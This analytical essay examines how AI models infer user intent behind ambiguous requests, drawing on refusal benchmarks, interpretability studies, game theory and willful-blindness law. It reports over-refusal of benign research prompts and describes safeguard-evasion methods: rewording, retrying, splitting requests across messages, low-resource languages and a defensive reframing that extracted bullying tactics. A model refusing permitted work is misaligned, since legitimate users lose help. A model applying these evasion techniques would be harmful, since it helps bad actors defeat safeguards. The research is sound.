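Stronger models have come out since these tests and may have narrowed the gap. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell when someone is snooping, because the right answer in an implicature test is whatever most people understand by the words. A hundred people might all assume that whoever asks "How do I get into a locked phone?" forgot a code, and the sender could still be trying to get into someone else's phone.

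The same problem affects the training of safety classifiers, the models that sort prompts into harmful and safe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a method that trains classifiers to write out the user's intent before giving a verdict. A judge model compares each description with one written by a human annotator. The method probably helps with disguised requests, but with a bare request the annotator is guessing too, so a classifier can match the annotator perfectly and still be wrong about what the sender wants.

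### One task with three stated purposes

The OpenSafeIntent test from Uppaal and colleagues is closer to the problem an assistant faces, because it keeps the task fixed while the wording changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. Its main measure, *triplet safety*, is the share of the 115 prompt sets for which a model answers all three versions safely.

Two models with the same average safety can differ in triplet safety, the share of three-version sets in which a model answers every version safely. A model that gives an unsafe answer to one version in every set is safe 67% of the time, but its triplet safety is zero. A model that answers every version safely in two-thirds of the sets and unsafely in the rest has the same average and a triplet safety of 67%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

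Models were most consistent on requests for plans and procedures, and less consistent when users asked for an explanation or for help with something that had gone wrong. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that explanations and diagnoses can help a malicious user indirectly, by describing how something works or where it fails. Privacy, which would include the locked phone, was one of the two harm areas with the lowest triplet safety.

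Each model also answered five wordings of every ambiguous prompt. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases and all five were unsafe in 21%. In the other 25%, some answers were safe and others unsafe. The rewordings preserve the meaning and the ambiguity, so there is little reason to think snoops would prefer one of them. By Bayes' rule, the choice of wording should therefore hardly change the probability that the requester is a snoop, yet in a quarter of cases the answer's safety varied between wordings. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, because many of the models ran on default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt.

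Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to ambiguous prompts by kind. Outright refusals were very rare.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level information on the topic requested | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

A high-level answer about locked phones might describe where screen locks are weak, while a reframed answer might explain how an owner can regain access through the manufacturer. Leaving out the steps evidently doesn't make an answer safe, since a general account can still point to the weak spot. But the comparison doesn't prove that reframing a given answer would have made it safer, because models may have reframed their answers to the easier prompts and given high-level answers to the riskier ones.

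To find out why models gave unsafe answers, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had failed on, without its earlier answers. They asked whether an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal would be appropriate. They counted a choice of "unrestricted" as a *detection failure*, meaning the model had missed the risk, and either other choice as an *execution failure*, meaning it had recognised the need for limits but not kept to them. Both were common. GPT-5.4 leaned towards execution failures, while other models more often missed the risk. The follow-up question may overstate how much models recognised at the time, because offering refusal as an option hints that something might be wrong.

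GPT-5.4 wrote the test's prompts from abstract summaries of tasks, so they may not resemble what real users type, and none of them is part of a longer conversation. Four people also scored a sample of one model's answers. For the ambiguous prompts, the automated grader's harm ratings averaged 0.71 points below theirs on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true unsafe rates may be higher than reported.

The most important limit of OpenSafeIntent is that no real user sent its prompts. A malicious version is malicious because of its wording, and an ambiguous version has no sender whose purpose a model could get right or wrong. OpenSafeIntent therefore measures whether models adjust to a purpose evident in the text, but not whether they can detect one that a user has left out.

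### Recognising harm without refusing

Execution failures are less surprising given how models process a request. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then take the difference to get a *direction* that represents harmfulness. They can then steer the model by adding that direction to its activations as it runs, and see whether its behaviour changes.

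Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along two distinct directions. Earlier researchers had found the refusal direction, and many assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm. A model can therefore refuse an instruction that it internally classes as harmless, which may explain some over-refusal.

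*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later supported the separation. It reports that the two directions are nearly unrelated in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with a cosine of 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). But across four models, refusal responded to harm in only two and to broader moral content in a third, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Only one of the two harm results rests on causal evidence, so the finding may not carry over to other models.

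Whether a model refuses a request it recognises as harmful can also depend on the language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model whose middle layers detect harm in much the same way in every language, but whose late layers write refusals more reliably in some languages than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) likewise traces safety failures in languages with little training data to how models act on the harm they detect. A snoop who writes in such a language might get an answer that the same model would refuse in English, even though his purpose is the same.

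Models can also represent what a sender wants without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave six open models messages from people sharing something they had made, who wanted either appreciation or criticism. Some messages only implied which one the sender wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations identified the implied wish 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words. Yet when senders made it clear that they wanted appreciation, three of the six models held back unsolicited feedback only 57% to 65% of the time.

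Developers could perhaps read a user's purpose from a model's activations when the message disguises or hints at that purpose. But Kwon put the clues into the messages, and researchers find the harmfulness direction by using prompts that somebody has already labelled harmful or harmless. When two people send the bare phone request in the same context, the model computes its activations from the same text, so they can't differ according to whose phone it is.

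### Why a refusal rate doesn't measure discrimination

A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at telling requests apart. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same research task on different proteins. The "benign" prompt names an ordinary human protein, the "borderline" one a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the "dual-use" one a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens.

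Weidener and colleagues measured discrimination with *Youden's J*, the refusal rate on the dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on the benign ones. A model would score 1 if it refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refused everything or nothing.

| Model | Refused overall | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
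| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, which would make it look like the safest model if refusal rate were the only measure. It refused dual-use prompts only 1.04 times as often as benign ones, so its refusals are almost useless for telling the two kinds apart. For Grok 4.20 the ratio was about 27. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, but it could not improve on the dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Most of the extra refusals were on benign research. Nearly all of Claude's refusals cited safety policy in much the same way, so the figures may partly reflect filters that Anthropic runs around the model.

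Youden's J counts every answer to a dual-use prompt as a miss, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, for example, could be a step towards a treatment. Gemini's low score may therefore reflect a more permissive policy. It refused 96% of the time on a separate set of 15 prompts that Weidener and colleagues wrote to be unmistakably harmful. More importantly for the locked phone, the three prompts in a set differ in how dangerous the protein is, not in who is asking. A model with a perfect J would recognise a hazardous protein every time but might still be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm.

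### What context can add

Earlier messages can supply evidence that the latest one lacks. Suppose 30% of snoops mention an ex before asking about the phone, compared with 1% of legitimate senders. That mention has a likelihood ratio of 30, which would raise the probability of malice from 2% to 38%. But likelihood ratios from several messages can be multiplied together only when each message adds something new. If a user tells the story of the forgotten code three times, the assistant has little more evidence than if he had told it once.

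Models also seem slow to revise their first reading as a conversation goes on. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues added a remark to some exchanges that could change what an earlier one implied. For example, someone who says they live close to a golf course implies that they play there, but the implication weakens if they add that the house is taking up their time. On natural conversations, people recognised the original implication and lowered their confidence in it 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning. GPT-5.4 kept its view 96% of the time when the added remark was irrelevant, but adjusted correctly only 32% of the time when the remark weakened or strengthened the implication. The figure for strengthening may be too low, because a model that is already certain can't become more so. But a model that is slow to update could miss a revealing remark halfway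 through a chat, or stay suspicious after an innocent explanation.

The deployment setting mostly changes the base rate of bad intent. If a chain of repair shops limits an assistant to logged-in employees, a smaller share of phone questions probably comes from snoops than on a public chatbot. The business describes the setting in its instructions to the model, so a user can't fake it just by typing a claim into the chat.

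The system prompt can have a large effect on refusals. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of their test prompts. Overall refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Some sensitivity is appropriate if the system prompt describes the users. It is harder to justify when only the description of the assistant changes, since that reveals little about the person asking.

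Even accurate information about the setting applies to everyone who uses the tool. The assistant can learn from it that repair staff seldom mean harm, but not which employee wants to look through a customer's photographs.

### Reading malice into indirectness

A likelihood ratio holds only for the population it comes from. Suppose 10% of snoops ask in a roundabout way, with apologies and no clear question, and only 1% of legitimate senders do. Roundabout phrasing then has a ratio of 10, so it raises the probability that a sender is snooping from a base rate of 2% to about 17%. But in a community where 20% of legitimate senders write this way out of courtesy, and the rate among snoops is still 10%, the ratio is 0.5 and the same phrasing lowers the probability to about 1%. An assistant that applied the first ratio to everyone would mistake this community's courtesy for evidence of snooping.

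Some evidence suggests that models err towards suspicion. Arai and Ren found that models sometimes read ill will into remarks that people took kindly. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People read this as an offer of help, but the models chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Prompting models to interpret speakers charitably improved the smaller models' scores but made little difference to the larger ones.

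That experiment didn't compare cultures or dialects, and it involved no refusals. Arai and Ren warn that their data reflect the social norms of English speakers and probably won't generalise to other settings. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took their human standard from native English speakers with university degrees, living in Canada, the United States or Britain. A model could match those readers closely and still misjudge someone who learned to make requests elsewhere. None of these tests measures how often that happens, or whether it leads assistants to refuse such people more often.

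## The exchange between user and assistant as a game

An assistant that can't tell owners from snoops by their words still has to answer or refuse. The model that Pinker and colleagues built for the traffic stop only partly fits this situation. The user takes the driver's place and the assistant takes the officer's, but the driver has to guess what kind of officer he faces, whereas a snoop can find out how the assistant behaves by trying it. Instead, the assistant has to guess what kind of person is asking.

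The driver also gets one attempt, and can be arrested for misjudging it. A snoop who is refused loses only a few seconds and can easily reword the request and try again. Because the assistant applies one policy to everyone, a wording that works for one snoop works for the rest.

Hinting at a bribe works at the roadside because the corrupt officer takes the money on weaker evidence than the honest officer needs for an arrest. A single assistant can have a similar gap between what it needs to help and what it needs to refuse. It only has to understand a hint to act on it, but to refuse it must be sure enough that the user means harm. Suppose an assistant answers every request it understands unless it puts the chance of malice above 50%. If a man hints that he would like to get into his sister's phone, and the assistant understands him but puts the chance of malice at 30%, it gives him instructions.

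A mistaken refusal is usually a much smaller wrong than a false arrest, so the assistant needs less proof than the honest officer does. How much it needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The help threshold

Let b be the benefit of answering a legitimate user and h the added harm of answering a malicious one, and count a refusal as zero. If p is the posterior probability of malice, then an answer is worth on average:

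(1 − p)b − p·h

Answering has positive expected value when p, the probability that the requester is malicious, is below the *help threshold* b/(b + h), where b is the benefit of helping a legitimate requester and h is the harm of helping a malicious one. If b and h are equal, the assistant should answer anyone who is more likely legitimate than not. If b = 1 and h = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the assistant should refuse a person who is 98% likely to be legitimate.

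Anthropic gives Claude such thresholds in words. By the formula, declining a task because one user in a million is malicious implies that the harm is about a million times the benefit. Carrying out a task that most requesters want for bad ends makes sense if the harm is smaller than the benefit. Bimaj (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots*, built a threshold into a working chatbot that estimates the probability of an attacker and then allows the request, restricts it or asks for clarification. Its threshold for restricting a request depends on the damage an attack would do and the value of serving an honest user.

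Suppose 1,000 people want to get into a locked phone, with b = 1 and h = 100. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. The 980 legitimate users all send the bare request. Of the 20 snoops, 15 state their intent openly and five send the bare request. The assistant refuses the 15. Only 0.5% of the 985 bare requests are malicious, and the assistant should answer them because the benefit of 980 outweighs the harm of 500, for a net value of +480.

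Then the 15 learn to leave out their purpose. All 1,000 people now send the same words, and 2% of them are malicious. Answering them all is worth 980 − 2,000, or −1,020, so the assistant should refuse everyone. The owners lose the help they had, even though they ask the same way as before.

### Adaptation and commitment

Refusing every bare request isn't a stable strategy either. If bare requests never work, the 15 requesters who hide their intent have no reason to make them. Once they go back to blunt wording, the assistant can safely answer bare requests again, which gives the 15 a reason to go back to rewording.

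To find where this cycle could settle, we need the snoops' payoffs. Suppose the instructions are worth 10 to a snoop, and the effort of rewording subtracts 2 for each of the 15. The other five make bare requests by habit, which takes them no extra effort. If the assistant answers bare requests with probability q, a snoop who rewords can expect 10q − 2, so rewording is worthwhile only when q is above 0.2.

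In equilibrium, both sides have to mix. The assistant will answer some bare requests and refuse others only if answering and refusing are worth the same to it. This happens when 9.8 of the bare askers are malicious, because the harm of 980 then cancels the benefit. Those 9.8 are the habitual five plus an average of 4.8 of the 15. The 15 will split between rewording and staying blunt only if the assistant answers exactly 20% of bare requests. Answering bare requests then has a net value of zero, so the assistant does no better than if it refused them all.

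A developer can do better through *commitment*, which means fixing the response rule in advance and keeping to it. If the assistant answers just under 20% of bare requests, the drawbacks of rewording slightly outweigh its benefits, so the 15 keep asking bluntly. The assistant then gains almost 20% of 480, or about 96.

| Rule for bare requests | Snoops who ask barely | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all, before anyone adapts | 5 | +480 |
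| Answer all, after the 15 adapt | 20 | −1,020 |
| Refuse all | 5 | 0 |
| No commitment, answer 20% | 9.8 on average | 0 |
| Commit to answering just under 20% | 5 | about +96 |

The assistant has to commit to the rule because breaking it would bring a short-term gain. While the 15 stay blunt, every bare request looks worth answering, and answering them all would raise the value from 96 to 480 until the snoops noticed.

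The gain from commitment is also small. The rule turns away about four in five legitimate users, and it depends on the effort of rewording. The highest safe probability of answering is that effort divided by what the snoop stands to gain. Leaving out a clause takes hardly any effort, so the value of 2 may be far too high. At 0.1, the assistant could safely answer only 1% of bare requests, and commitment would be worth less than 5.

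The same logic appears in *strategic classification*, the study of decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives the example of a university that relies on test scores, which applicants can raise by practising without becoming better students. Suppose everyone starting on 50 or more is qualified, and each extra point takes effort equal to a third of what admission is worth to the applicant. A cutoff at 50 would let in unqualified applicants who start on 48 or 49. Moving the cutoff to 52 keeps them out, but qualified applicants who start on 50 or 51 then have to raise their scores to get in.

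If the chance of admission instead rises gradually with the score, an extra point may not be worth the effort, and then nobody has a reason to inflate their score. Under fairly simple assumptions about the effort of raising a score, Braverman and Garg prove that the most efficient rule has this property, counting both accuracy and the effort it forces on qualified people. They also prove that this rule is unstable, because once applicants stop gaming their scores, the university would select more accurately by breaking its published rule. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, reach a similar result for accuracy alone, finding that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed rule and is sometimes better.

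Braverman and Garg name two practical obstacles, and both apply to assistants. First, the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. Even without such a law, two owners who typed the same sentence could fairly object if only one got help. Second, when many institutions make similar decisions, each has little reason to hold back for the sake of the whole market. One developer's restraint doesn't deter a snoop who can ask a competitor's assistant the same question.

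Developers can commit to a rule. A trained model keeps its behavior until somebody retrains it, and breaking a published promise damages a company's reputation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public commitments, including one never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. That promise concerns OpenAI's own conduct, but a company could publish a refusal rule in the same way. However, publishing a rule also lets snoops learn which wordings to avoid. Braverman and Garg doubt that secrecy is a practical alternative, because some information about a rule always leaks.

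### Asking again

Random refusal works only if a refusal is final. If each new attempt has a fresh 20% chance of success, a snoop has a 67% chance of succeeding within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten. Even one free retry raises his chance to 36%, which makes rewording worth 3.6 for an effort of 2.

The developer could lower the probability of answering to about 2.2%, so that even ten attempts aren't worthwhile. But if owners give up after one refusal while snoops persist, the 980 owners get a total benefit of about 22. The five habitual bare askers succeed 20% of the time and do an expected harm of 100, so refusing everyone would be better.

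*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes models by whether people learn the result of the random draw before they choose how to present themselves. A user with one attempt has to choose before he knows the result, while a user with unlimited attempts effectively sees each draw and can keep trying until one is favourable.

A developer could make one draw per account and keep the result, so that asking again changes nothing. The snoop might then open another account or rephrase the question so that the assistant treats it as new. Users already get some unintended extra draws, since rewording an ambiguous prompt in the OpenSafeIntent test often turned a safe answer into an unsafe one.

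A persistent user can also spread a request over several messages, none of which would be worth refusing alone. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, model such a conversation as a game in which earlier messages can determine whether a new one is harmless or completes something harmful. They prove that an assistant that sees only a fixed number of recent messages can't, in general, rule out every harmful outcome and still be useful to benign users, because it may no longer see the message that matters.

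One proposed remedy is a "watchman", a running record of whatever is relevant to safety. In the worst case, an exact record needs exponentially many states, but an approximate one may be good enough. The record covers only what the assistant can connect, so a user can still evade it by starting a new conversation, unless somebody links that conversation to the earlier one.

La Malfa and colleagues require zero failures against every malicious user, however rare, so they don't need to estimate a base rate. But this requirement is like setting h so high that the help threshold falls to zero. They show that an assistant that refuses everything is optimal if safety is the only goal, so they look for the most helpful assistant among those that never fail. The help threshold is more permissive because it allows some harm when enough other people benefit.

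### Signals that snoops can't afford

Owners could avoid these problems if they could show who they are, but a stated purpose is cheap talk, which a snoop can copy. In the theory of cheap talk, founded by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, how much of the truth a sender reveals depends on how closely the sender's interests match the receiver's. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) explain in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* that a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but may disclose only a rough category or randomly blur the message when their interests diverge.

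Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show how little effort it can take to state an acceptable purpose. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and Claude refused. Then they said they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and wanted to be prepared. Claude approved of thinking ahead and listed patterns to watch for that would be just as useful to a bully, such as correcting someone in public over small things.

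A signal separates the two types only if sending it burdens them by different amounts. In the example above, the instructions are worth 1 to an owner and 10 to a snoop. A fee of 5, or a form that is just as burdensome for everyone, would deter owners but not snoops, and a fee above 10 would deter both. To admit only owners, the signal's burden must be less than 1 for an owner and more than 10 for a snoop. Proof of purchase might work, since an owner only has to find it, while a snoop would have to forge it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) similarly requires that any context a safety system relies on be hard to manipulate.

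Economists have also studied communication in which lying is possible but penalized. In a model by Navin Kartik, the penalty can range from zero, which gives cheap talk, to infinity, which gives verifiable disclosure, where a sender can keep quiet but can't lie. A long conversation might put an assistant somewhere between the two. Mattsson and colleagues suggest follow-up questions that a real target of bullying could answer more readily than a bully, such as what has happened so far and how it felt. They also point out that an attacker can invent experiences, or behave well for several rounds, if the advice he gets at the end is worth the effort.

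### Adding a detector

Another approach leaves the message free to send and looks for signs that it is false. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) adds a detector to the signaling game. A useful detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the sender lies than when the sender tells the truth. The receiver updates its beliefs twice, first on the message and then on whether the alarm was raised. In the paper's example, an attacker tests each computer on a network for signs that it is a disguised decoy. If all senders use the same message, the first update changes nothing, and the receiver learns only from the detector.

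In the locked-phone example, all 20 snoops have learned to send the bare request, and without more evidence the assistant should refuse everyone. Suppose the assistant also has the detector from the earlier example, which flags 95% of snoops and 5% of legitimate users, and that it works from something other than the wording, such as account history. Of the 932 people it doesn't flag, one is a snoop, so answering them is worth 931 − 100, or +831. Answering the 68 it flags would be worth 49 − 1,900, or −1,851, so the assistant should refuse them. The detector can therefore restore help to 95% of the owners, even though most of the people it flags are innocent.

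*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) solves the game in general and finds that the receiver ignores both the message and the alarm when one type of sender is common enough. With the numbers here, the assistant should answer even the senders it flagged if fewer than about 0.05% of senders were malicious, and refuse even those it had cleared if more than about 16% were.

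When the two types are more evenly mixed, the game usually has no equilibrium in which all senders use the same message. Some senders lie and some don't, and the receiver sometimes disregards the evidence. Pawlick and colleagues compared aggressive detectors, which catch more lies but raise more false alarms, with conservative ones. If the receiver gains equally from recognising either type, senders tell the truth at least half the time when the detector is aggressive and at most half the time when it is conservative. In numerical trials, the receiver did best with a detector that missed lies and raised false alarms equally often. Deceptive senders sometimes gained when the detector improved.

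I would not carry those last results straight over to an assistant, because the games differ in two ways.

In their game, both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong, whereas an owner wants the assistant to guess right. Their detector also responds to lies, and a bare request doesn't contain one. A story about a forgotten code might contradict what the same account wrote earlier, but a snoop who doesn't say whose phone it is hasn't lied. A reliable lie detector would still help indirectly. Owners could safely tell their stories and snoops couldn't, so claiming to own the phone would become a costly signal and silence would start to look suspicious.

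*LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) models a sender, such as a phisher, who steers a language model to write a message. The receiver's awareness determines which features of the language it perceives, and Zhu calls the resulting gaps "systematic blindness". In numerical experiments, phishing succeeded less often when receivers became more aware and when guardrails made deceptive steering harder.

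Zhu also looks for ways to bring about benign pooling, in which different senders send the same harmless kind of message. This would help against phishing, where the message itself causes the harm, but not in the locked phone case, where the snoop's message is already harmless and the harm comes from the reply.

### Advice that reaches both sides

Mattsson and colleagues also asked Claude for a reply to the coworker question that would help the person only if they were sincere. With such a reply, an assistant might not have to guess the person's intent. Claude said no answer could help only sincere people, but it could get close by writing from the target's point of view. It recommended keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager.

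One paper's main theorem concerns a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both can read an AI's advice, and the attacker can work out anything the defender can. Under these conditions, if the advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, the attacker can always find his own. Her best strategy already contains most of what he needs, and he can get the rest by solving a set of linear equations.

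The theorem rules out helping one side perfectly while helping the other less than perfectly, but it still allows good, imperfect advice. Another example has four equally likely situations. Knowing which one holds helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If an AI always tells both sides the situation, the defender's average payoff stays at 1/2. If it reveals the situation only in the two cases where knowing helps her, her payoff rises to 3/4 and the attacker cannot use the information. This requires the AI to know which facts favour whom, which is harder in an office than in a game with four situations.

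Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off, even though it tries to help her. In one, the defender can guess which of two situations holds or decline to guess, and she loses 10 if she guesses wrong. Without the AI, she declines, the attacker plans for that, and her payoff is 3. If an AI privately tells her the truth, she guesses correctly, but the attacker anticipates this and switches to a move that reduces her payoff to 2.

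The loss is larger in a game where the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, he chooses a minor attack because it is safer, and she gets 2 whether she is strong or weak. If an AI can publicly prove her strength, it does so whenever she is strong, the attacker leaves her alone, and she gets 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker can now infer that she is weak. He launches a major attack, and she gets −10. Her average falls from 2 to −3.5. A commitment to stay silent in every case would avoid this, but without one the AI will prove her strength whenever she is strong, because doing so helps her in that case.

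Proof of ownership could expose some phone owners to refusal in the same way. When only five snoops sent the bare request, the assistant answered everyone who sent it. If 900 of the 980 owners could prove that the phone was theirs, 80 owners and five snoops would be left without proof. Nearly 6% of that group would be malicious, well above the threshold, so the assistant should refuse them. The total value would rise from 480 to 900, but 80 owners would lose help they used to get because the other owners could prove ownership.

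These games show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to make their point, and the AI in their models has far more information than a real assistant. Also, an owner who has forgotten a code isn't competing with a snoop. The coworker question fits the theorem better, because the advice that prepares one person is also useful to the person she fears.

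### Testing the assumptions

The help threshold is only as accurate as its inputs, and developers don't have reliable figures for most of them. The table shows how the right decision changes with the harm, for the two shares of malicious senders in the phone example.

| Harm per malicious user served (benefit = 1) | Help threshold | If 0.5% are malicious | If 2% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Answer | Answer |
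| 100 | 1.0% | Answer | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |

An uncertain base rate doesn't by itself favour refusal. If a developer thinks it equally likely that 0.1% or 3.9% of senders are malicious, the expected value of answering is the same as if the share were known to be 2%. But a developer who doesn't know whether the average is nearer 0.5% or 2% can't say whether answering or refusing is right when h is 100.

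The harm is at least as hard to estimate. The estimate has to cover everything from a jealous glance at someone's messages to stalking, and a few terrible cases can dominate the average. Anthropic lists relevant considerations, including how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented, but doesn't assign them numbers, which would be hard to do honestly. The formula is more useful for showing where people disagree. If two people agree that 1% of senders are malicious but disagree about whether to answer, they must disagree about the stakes.

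The adaptation example assumes that every snoop reacts to incentives, which real users often don't. Answering all bare requests remains worthwhile as long as no more than four of the 15 blunt snoops learn to reword. If most snoops never think about their wording, or take months to learn, a simple rule of refusing blunt requests and answering bare ones could work for a long time. A developer could use company logs to learn at least part of how quickly users change their wording after a refusal.

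The availability of the same help elsewhere also matters, because h includes only the harm an answer adds. If nine snoops in ten would have found the instructions through a search engine, the added harm falls from 100 to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. If nine owners in ten would also have found them, the benefit falls from 1 to 0.1 and the threshold goes back to about 1%. Easy availability, which people often cite to justify answering, therefore favours answering only when snoops are more likely than owners to find the instructions elsewhere. It also makes a mistake about either group less serious, and it can weaken the incentive to adapt. A snoop who gains only 1 from the assistant's answer, because he could probably have found the steps elsewhere, won't spend an effort of 2 on disguising his question.

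## Willful blindness: when not asking counts as knowing

An assistant that gets a request about a locked phone, with no context, could ask whose phone it is. If it answers without asking, and the phone turns out to belong to the sender's ex, the developer can truthfully say that the assistant didn't know. Smugglers have long relied on the same excuse, since a courier who never opens the suitcase doesn't know, in the ordinary sense, that it contains drugs. Courts often convict him of knowing possession anyway, under the doctrine of *willful blindness*. Someone who believes a fact is highly probable, and deliberately avoids confirming it, can count in law as knowing it.

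### Four states of mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted for states to adapt, ranks four such states of mind. Suppose a phone shop clerk unlocks a stolen phone for the thief.

| State of mind | The clerk |
|---|---|
| Purpose | wants to help a thief get into a stolen phone |
| Knowledge | is aware that the phone is stolen |
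| Recklessness | consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is stolen |
| Negligence | doesn't notice that risk, but should |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A more culpable state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so the clerk who knew is also guilty of a crime that requires only recklessness. But the clerk who was merely reckless isn't guilty of a crime that requires knowledge, which gives him a reason not to find out.

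Section 2.02(7) of the Code makes that harder by treating a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Some states have enacted the rule, and the Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) repeats it almost word for word. The rule applies only to existing facts. For a future result, the Code requires the person to be aware that it is practically certain. When the sender types the question, whose phone it is and what he wants with it are already facts, so the rule could in principle apply to them, but whether he will go on to read anyone's messages is a future result.

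### The car from Tijuana

Most later American cases on willful blindness start from Judge Browning's opinion in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered to sell marijuana to two visitors from Los Angeles. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car north across the border. One of them refused because it didn't sound right to him. The other, Jewell, took the job and arrived at the border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

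Jewell testified that he hadn't known it was there. According to a federal agent, he admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed the officers at the border wouldn't find anything either. He had noticed an empty space in the trunk but hadn't investigated it.

The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily claim to "know" things they are less than certain of. He also expected drug traffickers to exploit any rule that made deliberate ignorance a defence.

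Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the same court, dissented with three colleagues, objecting that the instruction focused on Jewell's wish not to know and left out how likely Jewell thought it was that the car contained drugs. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. The child may fully intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but he has done nothing wrong unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy also thought the judge should have told the jury not to convict if Jewell actually believed that the car was clean. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now includes both safeguards and also rules out convicting people who were simply careless or foolish.

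### The copied fryer

The US Supreme Court set out the modern requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, wanted to supply fryers to one of SEB's American competitors. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling its fryers.

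Pentalpha was liable for inducing others to infringe the patent only if it knew that those parties' sales were infringing. A lower court had decided that disregarding a known risk was enough. Eight of the nine justices found that test too loose. In their view, a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless defendant only knows of a substantial and unjustified risk.

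Pentalpha still lost, and Justice Alito could think of no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability". Unlike a driver who hints at a bribe, Pentalpha had tried to make its knowledge deniable rather than its meaning.

Kennedy, by now on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. He pointed out that someone can think a product very likely infringes a patent, look into it further and conclude that it doesn't. Such a person can't be said to know that it infringes. He also thought that judges shouldn't widen a statute by analogy, and that the doctrine was unnecessary because a jury can often infer actual knowledge from someone's efforts not to look.

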